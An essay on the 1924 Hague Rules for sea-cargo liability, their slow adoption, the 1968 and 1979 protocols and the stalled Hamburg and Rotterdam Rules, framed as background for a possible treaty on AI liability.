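# Why the Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules stalled, and what that suggests for a treaty on AI liability

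## How a sea-cargo liability treaty works

The Hague Rules are a 1924 treaty that determines who bears the loss when goods shipped by sea are lost or damaged. Their formal title begins *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1924). Roughly ninety states still apply some version of them, according to *The Hague Rules* (Russell, 2024), an essay by the head of cargo claims at Gard, which insures shipowners. Governments amended the treaty in 1968 and 1979, but have been much less willing to adopt the two United Nations conventions meant to replace it. Few major trading states joined the Hamburg Rules of 1978, and the Rotterdam Rules of 2008 have never taken effect.

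States have kept amending the 1924 Hague Rules, which were written for steamships, while most have not joined the newer Hamburg Rules or Rotterdam Rules. Shipping lawyers have argued for decades about why. The answer may now matter for artificial intelligence, because a firm can build an AI system in one country, a customer can run it in another, and the damage can occur in a third, with no AI liability treaty in force to settle who pays. Carriers and traders faced a similar problem long ago. How well the comparison holds depends partly on who the parties to a cargo claim are and what the 1924 rules require of them.

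### Carriers, cargo interests and their insurers

Suppose an exporter sells forty crates of machine parts to a buyer overseas. The exporter (the "shipper") makes a contract with a carrier, a term that covers "the owner or the charterer who enters into a contract of carriage". A charterer hires a ship from its owner, so the carrier may not own a ship. Once the carrier has the crates, the shipper can demand a bill of lading. The bill is a receipt for the goods and evidence of the contract. It can also transfer rights in the goods, so the shipper can pass it to the buyer while the crates are still at sea.

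The bill's role as a receipt matters most when something goes wrong. The carrier must record on it the identifying marks, the number of packages (or the quantity or weight) and the "apparent order and condition" of the goods. The condition is only "apparent" because the carrier usually sees just the outside of a crate. A court presumes the bill is correct unless the carrier proves otherwise. Russell points out that this gives buyers the confidence to pay against a description of goods they have not inspected. The shipper guarantees the particulars it supplied and must compensate the carrier if they are wrong.

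Suppose ten of the forty crates come off the ship soaked in seawater. The parties who stand to lose money on the goods, whether shipper, buyer or insurer, are called the "cargo interests". The buyer often claims on its cargo insurance instead of suing. The cargo insurer pays, takes over the buyer's claim and pursues the carrier. The carrier turns to its protection and indemnity club, a mutual insurer through which shipowners pool their liabilities to others. The dispute is therefore typically between two insurers, and the liability rule determines how much the carrier's insurer pays the cargo insurer.

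Both pools developed around the Hague text. Its principles underlie the clubs' cover for cargo claims, Russell writes, and cargo insurance premiums reflect what an insurer can typically recover from a carrier. In principle a trader might barely notice a change in the rule, since stricter liability should raise freight rates and lower cargo premiums. But insurers also want a rule whose results they can predict, and a new treaty starts with no case law. Clarke (2001), in *Cargo Liability Regimes*, a report for the OECD's maritime transport committee, noted that carriers and insurers attached particular importance to the case law that had settled the meaning of the Hague text over many years.

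### What the carrier owes

The bargain is older than the treaty. In the nineteenth century shipowners wrote ever wider exclusions into their bills of lading, and courts upheld them on the ground of freedom of contract. Cargo owners in the United States had enough influence to object, and Congress passed the Harter Act in 1893. In a lecture, Sturley (2024) called the Act "a more balanced compromise". It replaced the carrier's absolute duty to furnish a seaworthy ship with a duty to exercise due diligence to make it seaworthy. Carriers that met this duty were not liable for errors in navigating or managing the ship. In return, they could no longer use the bill of lading to exclude liability for careless handling of the cargo.

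Under article 3(1) of the Hague Rules, the carrier must exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy, to man, equip and supply it properly, and to make the holds and refrigerated chambers fit for the goods. This duty applies only "before and at the beginning of the voyage". The carrier has not breached it if the hull leaks in mid-ocean because of a defect that no reasonable inspection in port would have revealed. If the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed and this caused loss or damage to the cargo, the carrier has to prove that it took due care.

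Courts apply this duty strictly. In the *CMA CGM Libra*, an English case that Russell discusses, the ship's officers had prepared a defective passage plan (the written route for the voyage). That defect alone made the ship unseaworthy, and the carrier was liable for its officers' lack of diligence. The carrier could not defend itself by saying it had left the planning to professionals, because a carrier cannot delegate this duty.

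Article 3(2) adds a duty to handle, stow and look after the goods "properly and carefully". This duty runs from loading to discharge, so the parties can set their own terms for time the goods spend in a warehouse on the quay. The Rules exclude live animals, as well as cargo that the contract describes as carried on deck and that is in fact carried there. They also apply only where the parties use a bill of lading or a similar document of title. Clarke noted in 2001 that more and more goods were moving under simpler, non-transferable documents, so the Rules, read literally, covered a shrinking share of trade.

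Carriers had previously used contract terms to escape liability, so Article 3(8) voids any clause that relieves the carrier of liability for negligence or reduces that liability further than the Rules allow. It also voids clauses that give the carrier the benefit of the cargo owner's insurance. Such a clause would let a carrier treat a loss as paid by the buyer's policy, leaving the cargo insurer with nobody to pursue. A carrier may still promise more than the Rules require, as long as it puts the promise in the bill. The prohibition mainly protects the buyer, who takes over the bill without having had any say in its terms.

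In exchange, carriers got a time limit on claims. The receiver should give written notice of damage when taking the goods away, or within three days if the damage is hidden. Missing that deadline only creates a presumption that the goods arrived as described, which evidence can overturn. But under article 3(6), a claimant who does not sue within one year of the date the goods were delivered, or should have been, loses the claim.

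### The defences, including nautical fault

Article 4(2) lists seventeen causes of loss for which the carrier does not pay. Most are things a careful carrier could not have prevented, such as storms, war, quarantine, strikes, bad packing and defects in the goods themselves. The last entry covers any other cause, but to use it the carrier must show that neither its own fault nor that of its staff contributed. For most of the other entries, the text does not specify who has to prove or disprove carelessness, and litigants have disputed this for a century. Russell mentions a recent UK Supreme Court ruling on the burden of proof that favoured cargo interests.

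Two entries, unlike the rest, excuse the carrier even when its own people were careless. The better known is the nautical fault defence in article 4(2)(a), which covers the "act, neglect, or default of the master, mariner, pilot" or other servants of the carrier "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". If the officer on watch carelessly misjudges a turn, and the ship runs aground and seawater floods the hold, the carrier owes the cargo owners nothing. But the carrier would have to pay if the same officer stowed heavy crates on top of light ones and crushed them, because stowage is part of caring for the cargo, which article 3(2) governs.

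The line is much harder to draw on a real ship, where one pump or hatch may serve both the vessel and its cargo. *Nautical Fault* (Rochester, 2008), a doctoral thesis devoted to this defence, examines court decisions on refrigeration, ballasting, hatch covers and tarpaulins, as well as the clearer cases of collision and grounding.

The other exception is fire. The carrier is not liable for it "unless caused by the actual fault or privity of the carrier", which for a company broadly means fault among the people who run it. If a deckhand's cigarette sets fire to a cargo of cotton, the cotton's owner bears the loss, but the carrier is liable if the cause was faulty wiring that head office knew about. A protocol that the negotiators attached in 1924 confirms that they saw nautical fault and fire as special. It lets a state allow cargo owners to defeat any of the other listed defences, from perils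 of the sea to latent defects, by proving fault on the carrier's side, but it does not extend to these two.

The oldest argument in the field is whether to keep the nautical fault defence. Clarke wanted to discard it, arguing that it hindered agreement on a uniform regime and was incompatible with modern policy on safety at sea. Clarke added that carriers and their insurers already accept responsibility under other maritime laws for running their ships properly, and should not bear less responsibility towards cargo. Rochester grants that most commentators see the defence as an anachronism, but argues that they underrate it. By 2008 it had spread well beyond bills of lading, into contracts for hiring whole ships and rules for sharing the cost of a rescue between ship and cargo, so removing it would disturb all of these.

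Another argument for the defence is that a carrier whose officers strand a ship may lose the ship, so it already has a strong reason to want good officers, even without the threat of cargo claims. That seems right for a wreck but rather weak for a botched ballasting operation that ruins the cargo and leaves the ship unharmed. In any case, the defence protects carriers less than its wording suggests. In the *CMA CGM Libra*, the carrier paid even though the faulty passage plan was a navigational document, because the fault dated from before departure and so counted as unseaworthiness. Safety regulation and voyage data recorders also now supply much more evidence of what the crew did and when. Russell, whose employer insures carriers, concedes that shipowners find it harder than before to distance themselves from events on board.

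### The limit of liability

Even a carrier with no defence pays only up to a limit. Article 4(5) sets the limit at £100 "per package or unit", with the pound defined by its value in gold. If each of the ten soaked crates held £80 worth of parts, the buyer recovers the full £800. If each held £300 worth, the buyer recovers £1,000 and the cargo insurer bears the other £2,000. How the exporter packed the goods can therefore matter as much as their value. The buyer recovers only £100 for a £2,000 machine shipped in one crate, but the full £2,000 if the same machine is shipped as twenty packages worth £100 each.

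A shipper can lift the limit by declaring the nature and value of the goods before shipment and having this entered in the bill. The parties can also agree a higher limit, but not a lower one. States that did not use sterling could convert the £100 into round figures in their own currency, so even on paper the limit differed slightly between countries.

### How states join, change and leave a treaty

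A treaty like this binds a state only with that state's consent, and a signature is normally not enough. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a government that signs subject to ratification shows that it intends to join. Until it decides whether to ratify, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on none of the treaty's positive duties. A state that has signed gives its consent by ratifying, and one that never signed can do so by acceding. The time between signing and ratifying lets governments win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and there is generally no deadline. The United States signed the Rotterdam Rules on 23 September 2009 but has still not ratified them, according to the list kept by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission.

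A treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to bind its members, only once it meets the conditions its negotiators wrote into it. The conditions for the Hague Rules were loose. Within two years, the Belgian government would ask the states prepared to ratify whether to go ahead, and the treaty would take effect one year after they jointly deposited their ratifications. The 1968 amendment (*Protocol to amend the International Convention for the unification of certain rules*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1985) needed ten ratifications or accessions, including five from states with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. The 1979 amendment needed five, from any states, and the Rotterdam Rules need twenty.

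| Instrument | Year adopted | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules | 1924 | 2 June 1931 |
| First protocol | 1968 | 23 June 1977 |
| Second protocol | 1979 | 14 February 1984 |
| Hamburg Rules | 1978 | 1 November 1992 |
| Rotterdam Rules | 2008 | Not in force at 21 August 2026 |

The 1931 date comes from the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*, and the last line comes from a status table by UNCITRAL (2026). A slow start alone is weak evidence that a treaty will fail, since the successful Hague Rules took almost seven years to enter into force and their first protocol took more than nine.

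A protocol is a separate treaty that changes or adds to an earlier one, and it binds only the states that join it. The Hague-Visby Rules are the 1924 Hague Rules as amended in 1968 and, for states that accepted the later change, in 1979. States that joined the 1968 protocol read it and the original as a single text, but they need not apply the new terms to bills of lading issued in a country that kept the old ones. The original Hague Rules therefore remained in force alongside the amended versions.

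A replacement convention does not automatically end the old one. According to the United Nations handbook, a later treaty can terminate an earlier one if every party to the earlier treaty has also joined the later one. Otherwise, states have to leave the earlier treaty one at a time, by denunciation. Under the Hague Rules, a state does this by giving written notice to Belgium, and the denunciation takes effect a year later for that state only.

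Whether a country has joined a treaty is also a poor guide to the law its courts will apply to the forty crates. The 1924 negotiators expressly allowed states either to give the treaty the force of law or to rewrite its rules into their own legislation "in a form appropriate to that legislation", and a parliament can copy rules from a treaty its government never joined. Russell notes that Australia and Germany have altered the Hague-Visby Rules at home in favour of cargo interests, and that Brazil is party to none of the treaties and applies its own commercial code. Brazil signed the Hamburg Rules in 1978 but never ratified them. Private parties can also adopt the rules by contract. The Hague Rules do not apply to charterparties, the contracts for hiring a ship, but owners and charterers regularly write them in.

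The Nordic countries went furthest with this. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all signed the Hamburg Rules on 18 April 1979, but UNCITRAL's status list shows no ratification from any of them. They still put several Hamburg provisions, including those on late delivery, into their shared maritime code. Clarke found that they continued to regard themselves as part of the Hague-Visby system.

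## How the Hague Rules won adoption between 1924 and 1938

Governments concluded the Hague Rules in 1924, but most of the world's shipping did not operate under them until 1938. The usual account of those years comes largely from one scholar, Sturley, who edited the three volumes of negotiating documents that other historians cite and also worked on the Rotterdam Rules, as he discloses in *The centenary of the Hague Rules* (2024). He ends the lecture version by suggesting that the Rotterdam Rules "could provide a solution to our current problems". The account needs checking because it describes a good treaty that started slowly and eventually succeeded, which is a useful precedent for anyone promoting another slow treaty.

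Sweeney (1993), in *Happy Birthday, Harter*, covers much of the same material and is more sceptical about what cargo interests gained. Faria (2009), in *Uniform Law for International Transport at UNCITRAL*, gives a different reason for the American decision to join. Neither is fully independent, since both cite Sturley's earlier research and Faria supervised the UN staff who supported the Rotterdam negotiations. Marten (2020), in *Confronting British Bullies*, draws on New Zealand and Australian archives but covers only the years up to 1907.

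### Two laws for the same voyage

In the early nineteenth century the main maritime nations broadly agreed on who should pay for damaged cargo. The carrier was liable even without fault, unless it could prove both that its own negligence had not contributed and that the cause was an act of God, public enemies, the shipper's fault or a defect inherent in the goods. British courts came to treat this rule as a default that contracts could override, so they upheld clauses excluding carriers' liability even for negligence. Most European and Commonwealth countries eventually followed them, according to Sturley. American courts let carriers limit their liability in many circumstances, but not escape it for negligence or for an unseaworthy ship.

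The difference mattered when the *Montana*, a British ship bound from New York to Liverpool, ran aground off Wales and lost its cargo. The bill of lading excused the carrier from liability for its crew's negligence. In 1889 the US Supreme Court held that clause void, relying on its earlier railroad decisions. Sweeney writes that British carriers responded with clauses that applied English law and sent disputes to London. They had reason to expect this to work, because in 1888 an English judge had enforced a similar exclusion against the owners of cattle shipped from Boston, while remarking that Massachusetts law would apparently have voided it.

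American exporters could not easily take their business elsewhere, because by 1890 foreign ships, chiefly British ones, carried 87% of the country's foreign trade by value. Michael Harter, a congressman from Ohio, proposed a ban on the exclusion clauses, and the House of Representatives passed it in December 1892. At a Senate hearing the following month, the committee's chairman found the bill's opponents too divided to be useful and told them to agree among themselves. After talks that nobody officially recorded, they and the shippers returned the next day with an amended text. The House bill had excused only errors of judgment by a crew that navigated "with ordinary skill and care". The Senate's version dropped that condition, which gave carriers the nautical fault defence.

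### The exporters' statutes

Exporters in Australia and New Zealand had the same complaint, since their meat, wool and fruit also travelled mainly in British ships. In 1872 seventeen British shipping firms told merchants in the trade to accept a new standard bill of lading or find other carriers. Marten describes how the colonies' chambers of commerce spent the next three decades on letters, congresses and draft bills, and won very little. Their demands were modest, and the bill that Sydney's chamber proposed in 1888 still excused carriers for nautical fault. By 1896 the merchants of Dunedin reasoned that "Half a loaf is better than no bread" and were ready to accept London's terms.

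Refrigeration made the problem more urgent, because a cargo of frozen meat soon became worthless if the machinery failed. In one case a carrier argued in court that it did not have to provide working machinery even at the start of the voyage. (It lost.)

The colonists used the Harter Act as a model. New Zealand copied its main provisions in 1903. Australia followed in 1904 with a stricter law, which expressly covered failures of refrigeration equipment and set a £100 fine for inserting a forbidden clause. According to Sturley, it also made the duty to provide a seaworthy ship absolute again. Eleven shipowners' organisations tried and failed to get the British government to block the Australian Act. Canada's 1910 statute, which limited liability to $100 per package, became the direct model for the Hague Rules.

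Sturley argues that these conflicting laws gave carriers a reason to want an international rule. That seems right, but the early statutes probably hurt carriers less than Sturley suggests. At an imperial shipping conference in 1907, New Zealand's premier called the bill of lading still in use "worse than useless" to everyone but the shipowner. The Board of Trade, the British government's commerce department, joined the shipowners in rejecting a fairer one. Australian officials reported in 1920 that carriers still printed sweeping exclusions in their bills, with small print making them subject to the 1904 Act, hoping that cargo owners would give up their claims.

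A law passed in London would be much harder to evade. Shipowners were powerful in Britain, but cargo interests had more influence in the dominions, the Empire's self-governing countries. From 1917 the dominions pressed for a single statute across the Empire. In early 1921 the Imperial Shipping Committee recommended one based on the Canadian Act, with a maximum value per package, according to *Shipowners’ Liability*, a newspaper report from that March. At a conference that summer, all the governments present, including Britain's, committed to introducing it.

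British carriers now faced regulation in their home ports. If they had to accept it, they wanted the same rules wherever they did business and comparable rules for their foreign competitors.

### A bargain struck before the diplomats met

Earlier attempts at a voluntary solution had failed. In 1882 the International Law Association, a private body that drafts and promotes common rules, published a model bill of lading that already distinguished careless handling of cargo from accidents of navigation, but it never won general acceptance. The Association issued optional rules in 1885 and withdrew them two years later. In 1905 its members split evenly on a proposal to extend the Harter Act's approach to contracts for hiring ships, and the chairman cast the deciding vote against it.

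The Association returned to the subject in May 1921, and this time a draft was ready in about a month. Sir Norman Hill, for the carriers, and James McConechy, for cargo interests, dominated the drafting committee, which also included bankers and insurers. In September the Association debated their text for four days at The Hague and adopted it unanimously, which is why the treaty later concluded in Brussels came to be called the Hague Rules.

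The 1921 rules were still voluntary, and carriers hoped that adopting them would make legislation unnecessary. *International Shipping*, a report cabled from London on 9 September, predicted that "a desire to escape legislation which is threatened in several countries" would probably influence the shipping companies. The report usefully supports Sturley's explanation because it dates from the time.

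British cargo interests wanted compulsory rules. Many shipping lines belonged to conferences, cartels that set common freight rates on a route and often common bills of lading. One speaker in the negotiating record, Comité Maritime International's *The Travaux Préparatoires of the Hague and Hague-Visby Rules*, complained that a shipper had to accept the conference's bill of lading or have the cargo refused. Under pressure from shippers, the Board of Trade announced that it was ready to introduce legislation similar to the Canadian Act. It also arranged for Hill to meet Andrew Marvel Jackson, the legal adviser to a federation of British traders' associations. The two discussed a compromise based on the 1921 rules that could replace the government's legislation.

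The Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers and insurers, took up the Hill-Jackson text in London in October 1922. It accepted most of the changes and redrafted the rules as a treaty. Six days after that meeting closed, a diplomatic conference opened in Brussels, with the CMI's president in the chair. Almost all the delegates from major maritime countries had attended the London meeting.

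The delegates changed very little. The only substantial amendment in the full conference concerned notice of damage and the time limit for suing. A smaller group met again in 1923 and mostly clarified the wording, though it also added the gold definition of the pound. Many delegates had arrived in 1922 without instructions from their governments, so the conference could adopt the text only as a basis for a treaty, which was not formally concluded until August 1924.

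Sturley presents the result as a compromise between carriers and cargo interests, but Sweeney calls the influence of shippers on it "slight". By Sweeney's account, shippers contributed little beyond the basic exchange in the Harter Act, and much of the new language, including the seventeen defences, came from the exclusion clauses in carriers' own bills. Both views can be true. McConechy and Jackson did agree to the text, but they were bargaining when freedom of contract was almost unlimited, so even a rule full of carriers' defences was an improvement. Exporters outside Europe and the Americas had little voice in Brussels. Of the twenty-six states that Faria lists there, eighteen were European, seven were from the Americas and the other was Japan.

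### Britain acts and others wait

The agreement between the trades made the treaty easy to enact in Britain. The government introduced a bill in March 1923, before the text was final. Lord Justice Scrutton, the most respected commercial judge of the day, objected that the rules were unclear and would breed litigation. A committee of both Houses reported on the bill in July, contrary to Sturley's account that the session ended with no action on it. An MP quoted in Hansard (1924), the record of parliamentary debates, blamed the bill's loss on the dissolution of Parliament that November. A new government brought it back. In June 1924 Sir Leslie Scott told the Commons that merchants and shipowners had settled its terms over years of meetings, and that the House could pass it "after very few minutes of consideration", according to Hansard. It became law on 1 August, more than three weeks before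 the diplomats concluded the treaty.

Sturley writes that other countries in the Empire soon followed. Australia and India did, but Canada, whose statute had served as the model, did not adopt the Hague Rules until 1936, and New Zealand did not until 1940. Canada and New Zealand already had laws like the Harter Act, which may have made adoption less urgent.

Outside the British Empire, only Belgium had passed a statute implementing the rules before 1936. The treaty entered into force in June 1931 with four ratifications, from Belgium, Hungary, Spain and the United Kingdom. Italy had given tentative approval in 1928 but held back until other nations committed themselves, and France considered waiting for Germany, Italy and Norway. In the early 1930s some British shipowners campaigned to repeal the 1924 Act because most of their foreign competitors did not have to follow the same rules.

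### How the United States came round

The first American bill came in February 1923, a month before the British one. Seven more had followed by 1930, but none reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. Sturley attributes most of the delay to apathy and misunderstanding, but a small group of shippers also opposed the bills. They accepted that the Hague Rules treated cargo better than the Harter Act did, but they hoped for a larger improvement and feared that a modest one now would rule it out. They had some reason to hope, because in December 1923 Senator Kenneth McKellar had proposed a bill to restore the carrier's absolute duty to provide a seaworthy ship, and he kept reintroducing it.

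In Britain, carriers had agreed to negotiate because they feared a national law that would be harsher on them. Some American cargo owners opposed the treaty because they hoped for such a law in the United States. They could block the treaty because few politicians felt able to judge such a technical subject, and Congress would not act while any affected American trade seriously objected.

The deadlock broke in November 1930, when the US Chamber of Commerce called the trades together. Participants proposed seven amendments to the pending bill. The bill's supporters accepted them, and its opponents dropped their other objections. Congress was then occupied with the Depression, and the bill's sponsor was too busy to hold hearings. At the next Senate hearing, in 1935, even former opponents testified in favour.

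Faria gives more weight to a court case. In 1933 the US Supreme Court ruled on the *Isis*, a German ship that had run aground near Bremen and damaged its steering gear. The owner's superintendent inspected it superficially and sent it on towards Hamburg, and it grounded again. The Court held that a carrier that had failed to take due care to make its ship seaworthy lost the nautical fault defence under the Harter Act, even if the defect had not caused the loss. Under the Hague Rules the defect had to have caused the loss, so the ruling gave carriers much more to gain from the treaty. Faria believes this revived the campaign for ratification, though Sweeney says only that it is "arguable".

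The ruling came three years after the Chamber of Commerce deal, so it cannot explain that deal, but it could explain why carriers pressed the matter once Congress had time for it. Sturley's lecture omits the case, although Faria and Sweeney both cite Sturley's longer 1991 history when discussing the case. If Faria is right, American carriers responded to much the same kind of pressure as British carriers had, but from a court.

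The United States joined partly on its own terms. The Carriage of Goods by Sea Act, which President Roosevelt signed in April 1936, kept the Harter Act in place for the time before loading and after discharge, covered imports as well as exports, and limited liability to $500 per package, then worth almost the same as £100. Congress also removed the words that made the carrier's duty to care for the cargo subject to the list of defences. Sweeney takes this as a sign that Congress meant to protect the duty from being weakened, but admits that the record is thin. The Senate had approved ratification in 1935, but voted on it again in 1937 because the statute differed so much from the treaty. No other party objected to the American reservations.

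### The wave of 1936 to 1938

Canada legislated barely two months after Roosevelt signed the Act. Within two years France, Italy, Germany, Poland and the four Nordic countries had also adopted the rules, which by 1938 covered the "overwhelming majority" of the world's shipping, according to Sturley. These countries seem to have been responding to the American statute rather than to American membership of the treaty, which did not take effect until the last days of 1937.

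It is harder to establish how far the American decision led the other countries to join. The evidence is fairly good for Italy and France, because both had talked of waiting for others, although France's list did not include the United States. For Germany, Poland and the Nordic countries, Sturley offers little evidence except the timing, and the easing of the Depression may have freed their parliaments to take up technical bills, as it did Congress. Some maritime powers had still not joined by 1938. The Netherlands, which had attended the Brussels conference, became bound only in 1957, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Australia applied the rules at home from 1924, but the same database dates its accession to 1955.

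The order of events is still some evidence of what adoption required. By the end of 1922, British carriers faced a credible threat of legislation, and the trades had agreed on a text. That was enough for Britain and a few other states to adopt the rules. Most maritime states waited more than a decade longer, until the United States, the largest economy, had acted. The United States first needed a deal among its own shippers and carriers, because the bargain that Hill and Jackson made in London did not bind them.

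This history shows that a treaty can recover from a decade of neglect, but it gives supporters of the Rotterdam Rules only limited reason for hope. Fourteen years after their adoption, the Hague Rules governed most of the world's shipping, whereas the Rotterdam Rules had still not entered into force at the same point, in 2022.

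## How two protocols amended the Hague Rules and left the basis of liability alone

Governments left the Hague Rules unamended for more than forty years. By the 1960s the pound had lost much of its value, and shippers had begun to pack goods in containers. Courts in different countries were also interpreting the same articles differently, a complaint the Belgian government repeated to its parliament in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Protocole* (1977). According to *The Hague Visby Rules*, a textbook chapter, the Comité Maritime International agreed on changes in Stockholm in 1963 and then met in Visby, which gave the changes their name. Diplomats signed a protocol based on them in Brussels on 23 February 1968. A second protocol, in December 1979, replaced only the unit of account in the limit of liability. Neither protocol changed the rules on when a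 carrier is liable.

### A new limit, by package or by weight

The £100 in the 1924 text meant £100 in gold, about 732 grams. In practice, some countries counted £100 in banknotes, and others had chosen a round sum in their own currency and did not update it. After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, £100 in notes was worth $240, while the American limit was $500. A court that applied the gold clause literally, at the official price of $35 an ounce, would have set the limit at about $824. The limit for the same crate could therefore differ by more than three to one, depending on which country's court heard the claim.

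The 1968 protocol limited liability to 10,000 francs per package or 30 francs per kilogram of the goods lost or damaged, whichever is higher. Its text appears in *Protocol tot wijziging van het Internationale Verdrag ter vaststelling van enige eenvormige* (1979), an issue of Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty gazette. The francs were a unit of account, each defined as 65.5 milligrams of gold of a set purity. At the official gold price, 10,000 of them came to about $663. This nearly tripled the limit in countries that had measured the 1924 limit in paper money, but it was about a fifth less gold than the negotiators had agreed on in 1924.

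The alternative limit by weight helped owners of heavy goods, because it was higher than the package limit for any package above about 333 kilograms. The owner of a five-tonne machine in a single crate, previously held to the limit for one package, could now claim up to 150,000 francs.

Once goods travelled in containers, a carrier could argue that a steel box holding forty crates was a single package. Under the protocol, the container counts as forty packages if the bill of lading lists forty crates, and as one if the bill lists only the container. Suppose seawater ruins ten of the crates, each weighing 200 kilograms. The limit is 100,000 francs if the bill lists the crates. If it does not, the limit is 60,000 francs, because the weight formula gives a higher limit for two tonnes of damaged goods than the 10,000 francs for one package. Shippers therefore still have a good reason to list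 the contents, but they no longer lose almost all their compensation if they do not.

The 1924 text let the carrier limit its liability "in any event". Courts that wanted to deny a carrier the limit for especially bad conduct sometimes relied on older doctrines, such as the common-law rule against straying from the agreed route. Under the protocol, a carrier loses the limit if the claimant proves that the carrier meant to cause the damage, or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result". This test is hard to meet, and ordinary carelessness is far from enough. The protocol also supplied a method for valuing the loss, which the 1924 text lacked. Courts start from the value of the goods at the place and time of discharge, using an exchange price or market price where there is one. The Belgian government thought these valuation rules were the protocol's most important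 improvement.

### Bills, crews and voyages

Under the 1924 text, a carrier could contradict its own bill of lading if it had the evidence. Suppose a bill records forty crates and the carrier can prove that only thirty-eight came aboard. Under the 1968 protocol, the carrier can still use that proof against the exporter, who knows what it shipped, but not against a buyer who took over the bill in good faith. The carrier may therefore have to pay the buyer for two crates it never received. This is the closest the protocol comes to changing who bears a loss. The change makes bills safer for buyers and for the banks that lend against them.

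In return, carriers gained protection against claims designed to avoid the limit. A cargo owner facing a low limit could try suing an officer or crew member personally, or suing the carrier for negligence instead of breach of contract. The protocol applies the same defences and limits to claims in contract and negligence, and extends them to the carrier's servants and agents, though not to independent contractors. A claimant who sues several of them still cannot recover more than one limit in total. A servant who causes damage deliberately or recklessly loses this protection.

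The one-year deadline for suing remained, but the parties may now agree to extend it once a claim has arisen. A carrier that has paid a claim and wants to recover the money from someone else gets at least three more months to sue, counted from the day it settled the claim or received the court papers.

The protocol also widened the range of voyages that the Rules cover. The original text applied to bills issued in a member state. The *Vita Food* decision of the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the Empire, had exposed a gap. The judges did not apply the Rules to a bill issued in Newfoundland that specified English law and omitted the usual clause adopting them. *The Hague Visby Rules* calls the decision an error. Member states must apply the 1968 text to a voyage between two states if the carrier issues the bill in a member state, if the ship loads in one, or if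 the contract adopts the Rules.

Belgium wanted the treaty to cover imports as well as exports, as its own statute did. The conference refused to make that the general rule, for reasons the Belgian government called "plutôt non juridiques" (not really legal). The treaty therefore still did not cover cargo shipped from a non-member to a member state unless the bill of lading made it apply, though any member could extend its own law to such cargo.

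### From gold to the SDR

Gold was a poor choice of unit. It had worked well enough while governments held the price at $35 an ounce, but from 1968 there was a free market price as well as the official one, and by the late 1970s the market price had passed $200. Ten thousand francs could be worth $663 at $35 an ounce or roughly $3,800 at $200, depending on which price a court chose.

The 1979 protocol replaced the franc with the Special Drawing Right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, which is valued against a basket of currencies. The Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Protocol (SDR Protocol) amending the International Convention for the Unification of Certain* (1979) sets the limit at 666.67 SDR per package or 2 SDR per kilogram. These are the 1968 figures divided by fifteen, so the negotiators ended the argument about gold without raising the limit. States outside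 the Fund whose laws did not allow the use of SDRs could keep limits of 10,000 gold units per package or 30 per kilogram, which the protocol treats as equivalent to the SDR amounts.

The protocols also had no article on inflation. By 2001, the limit of 666.67 SDR was worth roughly $850, while American consumer prices had risen about fivefold since 1968. Clarke recommended that any new treaty include an accelerated procedure for updating its limits, which some other liability treaties already had, under the name tacit amendment. Changing the limit in the Hague-Visby Rules takes another protocol, which every state must again decide whether to join.

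### What the negotiators left alone

The protocols kept the carrier's duty of due diligence and all seventeen defences, including nautical fault and fire. If a buyer's goods are lost because an officer misjudged a turn, the carrier owes nothing, so the new liability limit makes no difference to the buyer.

One proposal would have changed the basis of liability in the carriers' favour. In a case about the ship Muncaster Castle, the courts had held that a carrier is responsible for a ship repairer's carelessness even if it chose the repairer well. The "Muncaster Castle amendment" in the Stockholm draft would have treated the carrier as diligent if it had picked a reputable contractor, but the diplomatic conference rejected it.

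The history of the defences may have discouraged anyone from reopening them. UNCTAD's *Bills of lading* (1971), a report by the UN's trade and development secretariat, recalls that many delegations in the 1920s wanted to delete the whole list. One scholar described the position of the list's defenders as an ultimatum. Sir Norman Hill, who bargained for British carriers, said he would despair of persuading shipowners unless he could point to their "old familiar exceptions". This is good evidence of what carriers insisted on in 1921, but weaker evidence of what they would have refused in 1968.

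### Whether a narrow change was easier to accept

It is reasonable to expect a narrow amendment to do well. Insurers could keep relying on the case law on nautical fault and due diligence, and cargo insurers and protection and indemnity clubs did not have to work out a new division of losses. Each side got something it wanted, and a state could join without first leaving the 1924 treaty.

Both protocols were slow to take effect. The first took more than nine years to enter into force, and the second, which had looser conditions for entry into force, took just over four.

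| | 1968 protocol | 1979 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| States required | Ten, including five with at least 1 million gross tons each | Five |
| Fifth state joined | 19 July 1975 | 14 November 1983 |
| Tenth state joined | 23 March 1977 | 18 February 1986 |
| Entry into force | 23 June 1977 | 14 February 1984 |
| States that have ever joined | 24 | 23 |

The tonnage requirement did not delay the 1968 protocol's entry into force. The tenth state to join was Ecuador, whose fleet was nowhere near a million tons, so the five states with large fleets must already have joined. Even if five states of any size had been enough, the protocol would not have entered into force until October 1975. Singapore, the first to join, took more than four years to do so.

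The two protocols give some support to the claim that narrower changes gain members faster. The 1979 protocol was much narrower than the 1968 protocol, and it reached both five and ten members about three years sooner after its adoption. But seven of its first ten members had already accepted the 1968 changes, so they had less left to decide.

Belgium's own path suggests that much of the delay was plain inertia. Its Council of State, which reviews draft laws, reported in May 1972 that it had no comments on the bill to approve the 1968 protocol. The government sent the bill to parliament in August 1977 and ratified more than a year after that. It also told parliament that the protocol was not yet in force, when it had been in force for eight weeks. (Belgium is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty's official records.)

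Thirty-one states have joined at least one of the two protocols, about a third of the number that joined the Hague Rules. *The Dossier*, the Comité Maritime International's 2023 collection of documents supporting the Rotterdam Rules, lists 89 ratifications of the Hague Rules. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 24 for the 1968 protocol, including Egypt and Lebanon, which have since left. Its entry for the 1979 protocol, *Protocol amending the International Convention for the unification of certain rules*, lists 23, including Spain, which has also left. Japan, Australia, Greece and Russia joined only the later protocol, which also binds them to the 1968 changes, while Singapore and Sri Lanka joined only the earlier one and so never accepted the switch to SDRs.

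The United States, whose decision had mattered so much in 1936, signed the 1968 protocol on the day it opened but never ratified it, and did not sign the 1979 protocol. It therefore stayed with the original text and its $500 limit.

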